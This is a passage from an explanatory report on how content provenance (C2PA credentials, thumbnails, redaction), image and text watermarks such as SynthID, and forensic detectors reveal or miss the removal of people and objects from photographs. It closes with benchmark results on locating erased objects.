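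Thumbnails are the simplest way to find out what someone removed. C2PA provides for two kinds, one made when the software creates a claim and one made when it imports an ingredient. If the parent already has a thumbnail, the new manifest should refer to it; otherwise, the software should make one before the edit. A viewer can then compare the camera's thumbnail with the edited version's and see, for example, that a wall has replaced a woman. Because the camera signed its thumbnail, the viewer has a small reference copy with a known origin.

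"Should" is a recommendation in the specification, and even a tool that follows it may not preserve a usable record of what was deleted. Suppose the photograph is 6,000 pixels wide and its thumbnail 600. The woman would be easy to see, but a key card 50 pixels wide would shrink to 5, too few to recognise. A single still from a video would show almost nothing about a missing four minutes. The thumbnail may also be stored on a server, with only a link and a hash in the file. Under C2PA, such remote data is optional, and validators are not to fetch it during validation. If the server loses the thumbnail, or its owner deletes it, the photograph will still validate.

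The manifest also contains the camera's hash of the full photograph, which is more precise than the thumbnail. If the newspaper has kept the original file, anyone can check it against this hash and confirm that it is the version the camera signed. This establishes which version came first, which comparing two prints of an old photograph cannot do.

### Redacting the history

Provenance records can reveal that a witness was erased from an image, but they can also put witnesses in danger. A photographer's manifest may reveal where and when she took a picture and which camera she owns. C2PA lists threats to human rights and harm to vulnerable groups among the risks it designs against, and strongly encourages developers to let people control what goes into the record. For this reason, the standard lets a later editor redact assertions from the manifests of earlier versions. A newspaper could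 keep a detailed manifest in its own archive and publish a copy without the location.

When software redacts an assertion under the C2PA standard, the new manifest includes the missing assertion's address and a "c2pa.redacted" action with a reason. C2PA has four standard reasons: personal information, invalid data, a trade secret and confidential government material. Tools can also supply their own. If the picture itself hasn't changed, the software can put this record in a short "update" manifest.

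A second trace remains in the camera's claim, which still lists the hash of the missing assertion because changing the claim would break the signature. Anyone who later finds a copy of the assertion can check it against that hash, as with the erased log entry whose hash stayed in the tree.

The thumbnail is also an assertion. Earlier versions of the standard kept some embedded data in a form that tools could not redact, and C2PA gives this as one reason for moving such data into a type of assertion that includes thumbnails. An editor who erased the woman could therefore also redact the thumbnail that shows her, and could truthfully give the reason as "personal information present". A careful reader would learn that the thumbnail was missing, but not whether the newspaper removed it to protect her or to conceal that she had been in the photo.

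Other ways of withholding information are less visible. A tool can encrypt an assertion under a name that doesn't reveal what kind of information it holds. The white paper also mentions software that prunes or summarises part of a file's history. C2PA advises against replacing an existing set of manifests, since this changes the file's whole provenance. But it accepts that a publisher may want to remove everything about how an image was taken and edited, and leave only the publisher's own details. Readers of such an image see the publisher's signature but no parent listed. A missing parent is weak evidence of concealment, because a publisher with nothing to hide may produce the same record.

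### Phones and editing apps

The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches Content Credentials to photographs. According to Google's help page, when someone edits a picture that already has valid credentials in the Google Photos mobile app, the app adds the edit to them. The edits listed there include those made with Magic Eraser, an AI tool for removing unwanted things from a picture, and with the ordinary crop tool. If the photographer had used a Pixel 10 and erased the woman in the app, the result would be the second case above, a picture of two people with valid credentials and an edit in its history.

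Android Authority tried to defeat the system on a Pixel 10. Its tester edited a real photograph with Magic Editor, another of Google's AI tools, and tried to swap the credentials of the edited and unedited versions so that the AI edit would look like a picture straight from the camera. This and the other basic attempts at forgery failed, as expected with a signature tied to a hash. Erasing the credentials, however, also removed the sign of AI editing. One tester's basic attempts don't show what a skilled forger could do, but the results are consistent with the design, which makes it hard to give a picture a false history but easy to remove its credentials.

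Google cites research on the "implied truth effect", in which labelling only synthetic content leads people to conclude wrongly that anything unlabelled is free of AI. It therefore designed the Pixel 10 to sort media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI".

That division is also better for detecting removals, because the use of AI does not reliably indicate whether evidence is missing. An editor who clones bricks over the woman by hand can truthfully record a human edit. A photographer who uses AI to reduce noise gets an AI label on a picture that still shows everyone who was there.

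Products also differ in how well they protect their signing keys. C2PA runs a scheme that checks products, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two levels of assurance. A higher level means greater confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour, and that makes it harder to tamper with the software so that it signs a false history. But a product could reach the highest level even if its maker designed it to log every erased person as "c2pa.edited".

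### What C2PA promises and what critics can object

Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specifications should establish only whether the statements in a credential belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. They should not judge whether the file's history is good or bad, and C2PA doesn't present a valid credential as a guarantee of truth. Trust is based on the signer's identity, and readers decide how much to trust that signer.

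One objection is that this leaves too much to the reader. A valid signature makes a photograph look more trustworthy, and the two-person picture has one. C2PA's answer is that validators present the history so that people can make an informed decision. That answer is convincing when the history contains an unredacted thumbnail or a description like the one of the tree. It is much weaker when the history consists of "opened" and "edited", because the reader can't tell a removal from a change of background colour. Making the more specific names and "allActionsIncluded" compulsory for object erasers would meet much of this objection with little loss of privacy, because neither reveals who or what the editor erased.

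The objection that credentials are too easy to lose is harder to answer. C2PA accepts that platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt manifests, particularly social media platforms that resize pictures, and notes that many news publishers also strip image metadata. Its remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in a searchable store. A reader who finds a picture without its manifest can then look the manifest up using the picture's fingerprint, or its watermark if it has one.

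This recovery could work well for removals. The fingerprint of the two-person picture might lead to the manifest of the original, whose thumbnail shows three people. C2PA recommends that a person compare the results by eye. But this works only if someone has already saved the manifest in a store that the reader's software searches, and if the reader is suspicious enough to look.

A missing manifest is stronger evidence of doctoring when more genuine photographs keep theirs. Suppose that 5% of genuine photographs still have a manifest when they reach a reader, and that no doctored photograph does. A missing manifest then multiplies the odds that a photograph is doctored by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 95% of genuine photographs kept their manifests, it would multiply the odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

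The Pixel 10 comes closer to the second situation, at least for files straight from the phone. Android Authority concludes that if such a picture has no credentials, someone has either faked the phone's name in the ordinary metadata or erased the credentials. If the picture has passed through a messaging app or a social network, the platform may also have removed them.

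## What watermarks show after something is deleted

Platforms often strip the signed history from a photograph, and AI companies add watermarks partly because these can survive the loss. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the two as complementary, since signed metadata can hold more detail than a watermark. What a watermark reveals about a deletion depends on who added it and which changes they wanted it to survive. Suppose someone removes the woman from the warehouse photograph:

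| Type of watermark | If an AI tool erases her | If an editor clones bricks over her | If an editor crops her out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the AI tool to its output | Shows that AI made or edited the picture | No mark | No mark |
| Robust, placed in the original | Usually still identifies the source | Still identifies the source | Identifies the source unless the crop is heavy |
| Fragile, placed in the original | Breaks where pixels changed | Breaks where pixels changed | Reveals the crop if the mark records positions |

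### Marks that AI tools add

The most widely shared watermark of the first type is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper from the company, predicts that better generative models will make it harder to establish where a picture came from by detection alone, which is an argument for marking pictures at the source. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025, according to *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025). OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July.

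Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, whereas the checkers in Google's Gemini app and on OpenAI's website each recognise only their own company's marks. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, lists a different watermark for Meta's tools and another detector for ByteDance's, which include the video editor CapCut. An examiner may therefore need to run several detectors, and none of them will flag an edit made with an eraser that adds no watermark.

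Even within Google's products, it is hard to tell which erasers leave a watermark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced the watermark for Reimagine, a Magic Editor feature in Google Photos that can change a background or add elements (9to5Google, 2025). Magic Editor can also remove objects, as PetaPixel's *Google to Digitally Watermark AI-Adjusted Images in Magic Editor* (2025) notes, but Google's announcement mentions neither that function nor Magic Eraser. The absence of a SynthID watermark is therefore weak evidence that nobody erased anything in Google Photos. OpenAI also adds the watermark to supported images that people generate with ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex or its programming interface. If an editor uploads the warehouse photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a version without the woman, the new picture should carry the watermark.

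Watermarking can miss small edits. In the Reimagine announcement, Google warned that some edits "may be too small for SynthID to label and detect", such as recolouring a small flower in the background. This is a technical limit rather than a deliberate exemption, and Google didn't say how small is too small. An edit that small could still remove important evidence, since erasing the key card from the woman's belt might change fewer pixels than recolouring the flower.

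When the detector finds a mark, it can highlight the parts of an image most likely to contain it, or the marked segments of an audio track. After a spliced edit, a highlighted patch of brick between the two men would show an examiner where to look, but not whether the patch replaced a woman, a sign or a stain. After a fully regenerated edit, the highlight might cover the whole picture.

Cropping, trimming and cloning don't add an AI watermark because they don't use a generative model. They only discard or copy what the camera recorded.

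### Reading too much into a detector's result

In October 2026 President Trump posted photographs of restoration work at the White House, including a before-and-after pair of a column. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, Google's detector flagged the picture of the restored column as "made or edited with OpenAI". That result is consistent with someone using AI to repair the column in the "before" picture, retouch a genuine photograph of the finished work, or generate the entire scene.

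The picture itself provided better evidence. Reddit users noticed that the number of steps differed on the two sides of the restored column and that neither number matched the "before" picture. The two pictures also had suspiciously similar camera angles and fine detail. These details suggest that someone edited the "before" picture to make the "after" picture. If so, the edit may have removed signs of wear from a real column, but the detector would have given the same result if the edit had added a column to an empty porch.

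A month later, a harmless concealment caused the opposite problem. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, posted a photograph of his family watching football. The social network X displayed a note from users that called the image AI-generated, "as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool". Khanna answered that his team had used AI only to blur a family picture for privacy (Marsden, *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*), but many people remained unconvinced (Novak, 2026, *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*). The note claimed more than the tool can establish, because OpenAI describes it as a check for signs that its tools "processed" a file, which covers blurring part of a photograph as well as inventing a whole scene.

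Someone could exploit this misunderstanding. If the manager wanted to discredit the genuine photograph of three people, he could ask an AI tool for a trivial change, such as a slightly bluer sky, and circulate the watermarked copy. Anyone who checked it would learn that AI had edited the picture, and might conclude that AI had added the woman.

A negative result is just as easy to misread. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that if the checker finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. The same page also says that minor edits might not carry a detectable mark and that repeated alterations can destroy one. OpenAI's checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds nothing, which is the better policy. Results can also change from one check to the next. The Intercept (2026) reported in January that Google's system had flagged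 a White House photograph as altered with Google's AI tools, but tests after publication gave different answers. Anyone relying on such a result should save the exact file, the wording of the result and the date.

### Why a robust mark survives a removal

A newspaper could put its own robust watermark in the warehouse photograph before publishing it. A simplified version shows how much of the picture an editor could replace before the mark failed.

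Suppose the newspaper's software uses a secret key to assign a plus or a minus to each of the photograph's 10,000 pixels, then makes each pixel one step brighter or darker to match. To read the mark, a detector filters out most of the scene, multiplies what is left of each pixel by its sign, and adds up the results. The mark contributes 1 per pixel, or 10,000 in total. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. If an unmarked picture's total typically strays from zero by about 1,000 (one standard deviation), the marked photograph scores about 10 standard deviations above zero. With a threshold of 5, an unmarked picture would trigger the detector about once in 3.5 million tests.

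When an editor paints wall over the woman, 1,000 pixels lose the watermark and the detector's score falls from 10 to 9. That is still high enough to identify the newspaper as the source. The editor would have to replace half the picture to lower the score to the threshold.

Compression and resizing also lower the score, so a lower score is not enough to show that something was removed, and a detector that reacted to every small drop would no longer be robust. Today's systems train neural networks to place and read the mark, but their designers still have to decide in advance which changes the mark should ignore. Novak found that SynthID marks on two viral fakes survived processing in software such as Adobe Photoshop. That helps expose fakes, but it also means that someone could erase an object from a marked picture by hand without losing the mark. OpenAI acknowledges that its checker does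 not confirm that content is accurate or unedited.

Robust watermarks sometimes fail, but a failure doesn't show that something was deleted. The EBU describes a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI-generated images after they were cropped. Meta replied that its watermark should survive common edits but that a heavy crop may remove it. The EBU also saw Google's detector miss an AI image that someone had photographed from a screen. A missing watermark could therefore mean that someone cropped out a witness, that someone photographed the image from a screen, or that the file never had a watermark.

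A robust watermark is more useful for detecting removals when it can be used to look up a stored original, much as C2PA uses watermarks to find lost manifests.

### Deleting "not" from watermarked text

The conflict is greater in text, where one word can reverse the meaning. Several AI companies now mark text, partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Claude models that launch in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 will mark the text they generate, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU.

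According to Simons's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026), Claude's watermarking method builds on a text version of SynthID. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and often several choices would do equally well. When that happens, a secret key and the preceding text determine which choices count as matches, and the model picks those more often. A detector with the key counts the matches. In an illustration from Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), a marked paragraph has seven matches in eight places, and an unmarked one has four. Eight places are too few to prove much, since an unmarked paragraph would have seven or more matches by chance about 3.5% of the time.

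A longer passage provides much stronger evidence. Suppose the warehouse manager has Claude write up an inspection, and the report has 100 places where more than one word would fit. The detector finds 75 matches where chance would give about 50. Unmarked text would do as well only about once in 3.5 million passages. (Anthropic has not published its actual settings, so these figures are only an illustration.)

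The manager deletes "not" from the report's sentence "The fire exits were not clear". That word probably carried no part of the watermark, because the model had no other word that would have kept the meaning. The deletion changes the text before the next few words, so the detector will score those words differently. If four of them matched before and only two do now, the total falls to 73, which unmarked text would reach about once in 430,000 passages. The detector would still attribute the report to Claude, although the key sentence now has the opposite meaning.

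A watermark is easier to detect after words are deleted than after words are inserted, because unmarked additions dilute it. Even if a manager cut half of a report, the detector might find 38 matches in the remaining 50 places. Chance would produce at least that many matches in only about one in 6,500 unwatermarked passages.

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this kind of misuse piggyback spoofing. They showed that an attacker without the secret key can make marked text false or offensive with a few edits while the detector still attributes it to the model. A more robust watermark makes the attack easier, because it tolerates more edits. A reader who trusts the detector may then blame Claude for declaring the exits clear.

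A digital signature would reveal that a word had been deleted, but it would also fail if someone changed a line break, and it would be lost when a reader copied the text into an email. Neither a signature nor a watermark can confirm that a passage in an email is complete. Confirming that would require the original report.

### Fragile marks that locate a change

Ping Wah Wong described an influential fragile watermark in *A Public Key Watermark for Image Verification and Authentication* (1998). Many variants use the last of the eight binary digits that record a pixel's brightness, because changing that digit shifts the brightness by at most one step out of 255. A camera could mark the warehouse photograph as follows:

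1. It divides the 10,000 pixels into 100 square blocks of 100 pixels each.
2. It computes a code for each block from the first seven digits of every pixel, a secret key, the block's position and a number unique to the picture.
3. It writes this code, 100 digits long, into the last digits of the block's 100 pixels.

To check the picture, software recomputes each code and compares it with the stored digits. If the woman covered 1,000 pixels spread over 16 blocks, those 16 blocks will fail and the other 84 will pass. The software finds every altered pixel but also marks 600 unaltered ones in the same blocks, so recall is 100%, precision is 62.5% and F1 is 0.77. Smaller blocks would trace her outline more closely but leave less room for each code.

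Holliman and Memon showed in 2000 that if software checks each block by itself, a forger can assemble a new picture from valid blocks of other pictures with the same key. To erase the woman, an editor would only need to cover her with marked blocks of bare wall. Including the block's position and the picture's number in each code prevents this, because copied blocks then fail the check. The positions also expose cropping, since the remaining blocks are no longer where their codes place them.

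Self-recovery schemes also hide a coarse copy of the picture inside the picture. *Images with Self-Correcting Capabilities* (Fridrich and Goljan, 1999) proposes one that compresses each block of 64 pixels into a 64-digit description and hides it in the last digits of a distant block. When a checker finds that the woman's blocks have changed, it can use their descriptions, hidden elsewhere in the picture, to rebuild a blurred version of her. Of the three types of watermark, only this extension of the third can restore, without another file, some of what the editor removed.

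The recovery is incomplete if the editor also overwrote some of the descriptions. If the software stores them in random places and the editor replaces 10% of the picture, about 10% of the descriptions of the missing blocks are lost too, so the checker can rebuild about 90% of those blocks. If the editor replaces half the picture, the checker can rebuild only about half of what is missing. Storing each description twice reduces these losses to about 1% and 25%, but the extra copies take up space, so the software has to make each description coarser or alter the photograph more.

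### Compression and the limits of fragile marks

JPEG compression saves space by discarding small differences in brightness, and the last digits of the brightness values are among the first details lost. When a social network recompresses the photograph, nearly every block fails and the hidden copy becomes unreadable. The checker can no longer tell whether someone erased the woman or just uploaded the photograph. Semi-fragile watermarks are designed to avoid this by using features that moderate compression preserves. Their designers have to decide how much change to tolerate, and a watermark that tolerates more compression may also miss more small edits.

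Recent systems use trained neural networks to find a better compromise. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects which pixels of an image are marked. It could read separate 32-bit messages from areas covering no more than 10% of a picture, with less than one wrong bit on average. *OmniGuard* (2025), which combines an ownership mark with one that locates edits, reports a 20.7% improvement in F1 over an earlier system, *EditGuard*, on degraded images. That relative gain does not show how often a checker would find an erased person in a picture from a social network.

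If the original has a pixel-level watermark, the mark should be missing where something was removed and intact elsewhere, whichever company made the eraser. With SynthID, by contrast, the new material carries the mark. A clone brush could hide the removal, because copying bricks from the same photograph also copies their watermark. An edit that regenerates the whole picture may weaken or destroy the mark everywhere, which would show that the picture had changed but not where.

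Camera makers have little reason to adopt such schemes, because signed hashes and thumbnails serve much of the same purpose without altering the picture. Altering pixels also invites questions in court about whether the photograph is still the original. Platforms have even less reason to adopt them, because the platforms' own compression would trigger many of the tampering alerts. Public checking is also difficult. In schemes that use the same secret key for marking and checking, anyone who can check a picture can also forge the mark, so either a trusted company has to run the checker or the designer has to fit a longer public-key signature into the image. The EU's rules require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but they don't require marks in ordinary photographs.

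Fragile marks are more practical where files stay in one place and nobody recompresses them, such as on a security system's own server. A camera could hide a sequence number in each second of video, so a checker could detect a four-minute cut even if the file had lost its metadata.

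## Tests of image detectors on removed objects and people

A photograph of unknown origin often has neither a signed history nor a watermark, so an examiner can only look for traces that an edit left in the pixels. The best detectors locate an edit well if the software kept the original pixels around it, but poorly if the software redrew the whole picture. In two recent benchmarks that score removals separately from other edits, every detector was worse at locating removals than additions or replacements, even after training on the type of edit being tested.

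### What a detector measures

A digital camera leaves a faint grain in every picture, partly from tiny differences across its sensor and partly from its processing. If someone paints bricks over the woman in the warehouse photograph, the new bricks have a different grain, or none. Their compression history may differ too. A JPEG file stores a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each one. When someone edits a JPEG and saves it again, the original wall has been rounded twice and the new bricks only once, so the blocks in the two areas have different statistics.

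Software can also search for the repeated patches that a clone brush leaves, or for an edge where the lines of mortar don't quite meet.

AI editors add traces of their own. *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of them work in three steps. An encoder compresses the picture into a compact code, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) rewrites the part of the code that covers the chosen area, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. The new bricks have traces of all three. If the software keeps the whole decoded picture, the two men and the rest of the wall have traces of only the encoder and decoder.

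Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from many edited pictures which differences indicate editing. CAT-Net focuses on compression, while TruFor combines a learned fingerprint of camera noise with the visible content of the picture. A network can also learn patterns unrelated to traces of editing. For example, if the edits in its training pictures nearly always involve the most prominent object, it may learn to mark prominent objects.

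### Why redrawing the picture hides the edit

In a spliced edit, the new pixels still differ from the original ones in camera grain and compression history. When the whole image is regenerated, the decoder replaces both traces everywhere, so the filled-in area matches its surroundings.

Mareen and colleagues measured the effect in TGIF2, which they built from 3,124 photographs. They produced 271,788 edited versions with Adobe Firefly, two versions of Stable Diffusion and three models from the newer FLUX.1 family, and saved many of the edits in both spliced and regenerated form. Judging by the average similarity scores, two of the FLUX.1 models typically changed pixels outside the edited area by only about 6 brightness steps out of 255 when regenerating a picture. SDXL, one of the Stable Diffusion models, changed them by about 32 and visibly discoloured the pictures.

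Some edits covered an object, and others covered a random rectangle. The table gives the average F1 for the three best of the eight localizers tested, and for one of these after further training.

| Detector | Spliced, object | Spliced, random area | Regenerated, object | Regenerated, random area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
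| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MMFusion, after training on regenerated edits | not tested | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |

CAT-Net was the best at locating spliced edits but almost useless on regenerated ones, as expected of a detector that depends on compression history. The other five localizers scored 0.25 or less even on spliced edits of objects.

The last row shows that redrawing a picture doesn't destroy all the evidence. After training on enough regenerated pictures, MMFusion could often distinguish invented areas from copied ones, but only for software whose edits it had trained on. A version trained on FLUX.1 edits of objects reached an IoU of 0.69 to 0.83 on the three FLUX.1 models, but only 0.07 and 0.14 on the two Stable Diffusion models.

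TGIF2 does not score removals separately, and most of its edits are replacements. For the object edits, the instruction to the software named the object already there, so a cat was replaced with another cat. The random rectangle edits are closer to removals, because the software received no description and filled the area with whatever seemed to fit. But it was not instructed to remove anything, and a rectangle could cut through the middle of an object.

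### Judging the whole picture

A second type of detector gives one verdict on a whole picture, usually on whether it came from an AI model. Such detectors should do better on regenerated edits, because the decoder leaves traces across the whole picture. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 of them on regenerated edits, leaving out spliced edits, on which these detectors consistently fail. Eleven had an AUC above 0.8 on at least one of the Stable Diffusion models, but only four of these stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 edits. PatchCraft had the best average, 0.95.

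As with an AI watermark, even a correct verdict doesn't show whether anyone removed anything, and these detectors also give no location.

In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues tested three whole-image detectors trained only on genuine photographs and wholly synthetic pictures. The tests used 337,272 edited pictures and 30,620 genuine ones from three collections. The best detector had an AUC of 0.86 on BR-Gen, where the average edit covers 56% of the picture. It reached 0.69 on TGIF, the predecessor of TGIF2, and 0.52, barely better than guessing, on the new pictures in TGIF2.

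The size of the edit seems to explain much of this. All three detectors performed close to chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and much better when it covered more than 20%. In the warehouse example, the woman covers 10% of the photograph and her key card far less than 5%. But the small edits mostly came from the newest software, FLUX.1 and Firefly, whose edits averaged 5.5% of the picture. Pandolfini and colleagues therefore couldn't fully separate the effect of size from that of better inpainting.

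Their comparison of editing methods has the same problem. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.60 for regenerated edits and 0.71 for edits confined to a chosen area, which seems to contradict Mareen and colleagues. But their comparison includes FLUX.1 and Firefly among the regenerating methods, so small edits by good software probably lowered the 0.60 figure. On regenerated edits by the two Stable Diffusion models, the same detector had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92.

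Suppose an archive has 10,000 photographs, editors have erased someone from 100 of them, and an examiner sets a detector to flag 5% of the genuine ones. The detector would then wrongly flag 495 photographs, whatever its AUC. If the suspicion scores of the altered and genuine photographs follow bell curves of equal width, it would also flag about 75 of the altered ones with an AUC of 0.95, or about 17 with an AUC of 0.69.

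### Scores for removals alone

Two benchmarks let researchers compare removals with other edits. For *NeXT-IMDL*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) produced 558,269 edited pictures with 32 tools, including 15 for removals. For *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 115,013 edited pictures from a collection of photographs whose objects people had already labelled. Both groups trained localizers on one type of edit and tested them on all three types.

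The table shows results for MaskCLIP, the strongest localizer in NeXT-IMDL, and SparseViT, one of the strongest in GIFTBench. The NeXT-IMDL figures are averages over 6 removal tools, 11 replacement tools and 3 addition tools.

| Detector and score | Trained on | Removals | Replacements | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP (IoU) | Removals | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| MaskCLIP (IoU) | Replacements | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
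| MaskCLIP (IoU) | Additions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| SparseViT (F1) | Removals | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SparseViT (F1) | Replacements | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| SparseViT (F1) | Additions | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

A detector trained on added objects was much worse at finding where something had been removed, and MaskCLIP located almost nothing. Training on removals helped a great deal, but each detector still scored lower on removals than on additions after training on additions, or on replacements after training on replacements. The same was true of the other five localizers in NeXT-IMDL and the other four in GIFTBench.

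The tools differed between types of edit, so detectors might have scored worse on removals only because the removal tools were better. Li and colleagues used one tool, PowerPaint, for all three types, which allows a partial check. When MaskCLIP's training included PowerPaint edits of the relevant type, its IoU was 0.50 for removals, 0.63 for replacements and 0.79 for additions. The training sets were not identical, and the edits may have differed in size, but the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of tool.

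An average over all edits can hide this difference. If a test set had 90 additions and 10 removals, the version of MaskCLIP trained on additions would have an average IoU of 0.62 despite finding almost none of the removals.

Li and colleagues call removals a "universal donor" because detectors trained on removals do better on other edits than detectors trained on other edits do on removals. In the first and third rows of the table, for example, training on removals gave an IoU of 0.22 on additions, while training on additions gave 0.02 on removals. But the claim is too broad to guide the choice of training data, because all six of their localizers had a higher average over the whole test after training on replacements than after training on removals.

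SparseViT's scores are much higher than MaskCLIP's. This is partly because F1 gives higher values than IoU, but SparseViT's IoU for removals was still 0.71. Some of the removals in GIFTBench were made with older inpainting methods, which may leave clearer traces than the generative tools in NeXT-IMDL. Some of NeXT-IMDL's tools may also have redrawn the whole picture, and the benchmark doesn't score these regenerated edits separately from spliced ones.

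#### Detectors as an examiner would find them

Examiners usually have to use a detector as its makers released it. Dou and colleagues tested existing detectors on GIFTBench without further training. TruFor had an F1 of 0.27 on pictures from software designed for removal, compared with 0.61 on pictures with spliced-in material. Mesorch, another localizer, scored 0.27 and 0.62, and the newer Detective SAM scored 0.08 and 0.16. TruFor reached 0.76 after training on GIFTBench's removals, so its low score as released was due more to its training pictures than to the network's design.

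When a detector met an unfamiliar kind of edit, it mostly missed altered pixels and seldom marked untouched ones. A mark on the bricks between the two men would therefore deserve attention, but a blank result would be only weak evidence that no one had been there. However, both benchmarks calculate localization scores only from edited pictures, so the scores don't measure how often a detector marks part of a genuine photograph.

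Li and colleagues also had volunteers edit 500 pictures with Photoshop and 500 with Meitu, a popular Chinese photo editor. These edits appear to be removals, since the volunteers gave both tools a marked area and no written instruction. In the better of two training set-ups, MaskCLIP had an F1 of 0.57 on Meitu's edits and 0.24 on Photoshop's. The other five localizers scored 0.06 or lower on Photoshop's edits in that set-up. The low scores on Photoshop are discouraging because it is one of the first programs someone might use to erase a person.

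#### Erased people

NeXT-IMDL also divides removals by what was erased. MaskCLIP had an IoU of 0.24 on erased people after training on other erased people, and 0.14 after training on erased objects. After training on erased animals, it scored 0.01 on erased people but also only 0.02 on erased animals, so the low score on people probably reflects failed training rather than a difference between removed people and removed animals.

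Even the best of these figures is low. If MaskCLIP marked an area the same size as the woman in the warehouse photograph and reached an IoU of 0.24, only about 39% of the marked pixels would be in the right place.

#### Whole-image verdicts on removals

The whole-image scores are higher, at least in familiar conditions. In GIFTBench, SparseViT's AUC for pictures with something removed was 0.99 after training on removals, 0.93 after training on replacements and 0.88 after training on additions. So a detector can flag a picture as altered without being able to outline the altered area.

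In NeXT-IMDL, Li and colleagues trained a whole-image detector called FreqNet on edits by tools that take only written instructions, such as "remove the elephant". It judged about 97% of pictures correctly for two such removal tools and 98% for a third. Its accuracy was between 50% and 52% for six of the seven removal tools that fill an area the user marks.

Li and colleagues attribute such failures to "signal drowning", in which the many genuine pixels in a locally edited picture outweigh the few altered ones. Tools that follow written instructions often redraw the whole picture, which would explain why FreqNet did so well on their output.

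### Do detectors just look for objects?

Object bias is one explanation for the poor results on removals. A detector trained mainly on pictures in which someone inserted or replaced an object can score well by marking whatever stands out. In the warehouse photograph, a detector that does this would mark the two men, although the only altered area is the plain wall between them.

The random rectangles in TGIF2 test this explanation because they often cover areas that are not objects. On spliced edits made with one FLUX.1 model, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.73 on objects to 0.58 on random rectangles, and MMFusion's fell from 0.59 to 0.45. CAT-Net's F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.92, so the rectangles were not inherently harder to detect. Mareen and colleagues conclude that TruFor and MMFusion probably rely partly on the outlines or meaning of objects.

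With the older Stable Diffusion 2, TruFor's score instead rose from 0.83 on objects to 0.87 on rectangles. TruFor may therefore rely on visible content mainly when the traces of editing are faint, in which case the bias would get worse as inpainting improves.

In one example, TruFor was trained on regenerated edits of objects, then given a photograph in which editing software had redrawn a rectangle in the background and noticeably changed a sign. TruFor missed the sign and marked a tennis racket that had not been edited. Its training edits had included no tennis rackets, so it had apparently learned to mark prominent objects in general.

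Training on both objects and random rectangles reduces the bias. When MMFusion was trained only on regenerated edits of objects, its average IoU was 0.55 on objects and 0.42 on random rectangles. When it was trained on both, its average IoU rose to 0.62 on objects and 0.70 on rectangles.

In GIFTBench's tests, after training only on edits of objects, SparseViT had an F1 of 0.78 on other objects and 0.76 on backgrounds, and TruFor had 0.72 and 0.71. A strong bias toward objects should have produced a much larger gap, although the background edits tended to be larger, which may have made up for their weaker edges and plainer texture. When SparseViT was trained on backgrounds instead, its F1 was 0.81 on backgrounds but only 0.37 on objects. Detectors seem to learn the patterns of whatever collection they are trained on, and most collections contain mainly objects.

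Object bias also can't explain why removals scored lowest even after training on removals. Marking the most prominent object would usually be wrong in that training, so it wouldn't teach a detector to do so. A more likely explanation is that a removal leaves fewer flaws to detect. An inserted truck adds edges, shadows and texture that may all be slightly wrong, while a patch of new bricks only has to resemble the bricks beside it.

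### Small edits, compression and unfamiliar software

Localizers have trouble with small edits too. Li and colleagues sorted edits of all types into three sizes. When trained on large edits, MaskCLIP reached an IoU of 0.63 on large edits but only 0.07 on small ones. Training on small edits raised the small-edit score to 0.28. Erasing a key card is therefore likely to be harder to detect than erasing the person wearing it, although the card may be equally important evidence.

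An edit can also be harder to detect when the picture contains others. In GIFTBench, SparseViT's F1 was 0.85 on pictures with one edit and 0.72 on pictures with two to four. Dou and colleagues found cases in which a second edit drew the network's attention away from the first. If someone erased the woman and also replaced a sign, a detector might mark only the sign.

#### Compression

Compression impairs some detectors much more than others. PatchCraft, the best whole-image detector in TGIF2, had an AUC of 0.98 and 0.95 on uncompressed edits by the two Stable Diffusion models. Pandolfini and colleagues report scores of 0.60 and 0.58 for it after fairly strong JPEG compression. The scores of their own best detector fell only from 0.96 and 0.92 to 0.93 and 0.90. They had compressed its training pictures repeatedly, so it learned to use traces that survive compression.

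Detector rankings on clean files can therefore be misleading. PatchCraft would be a good choice for a file taken directly from the editing software but a poor one for a picture from a social network.

#### Sharpening with AI

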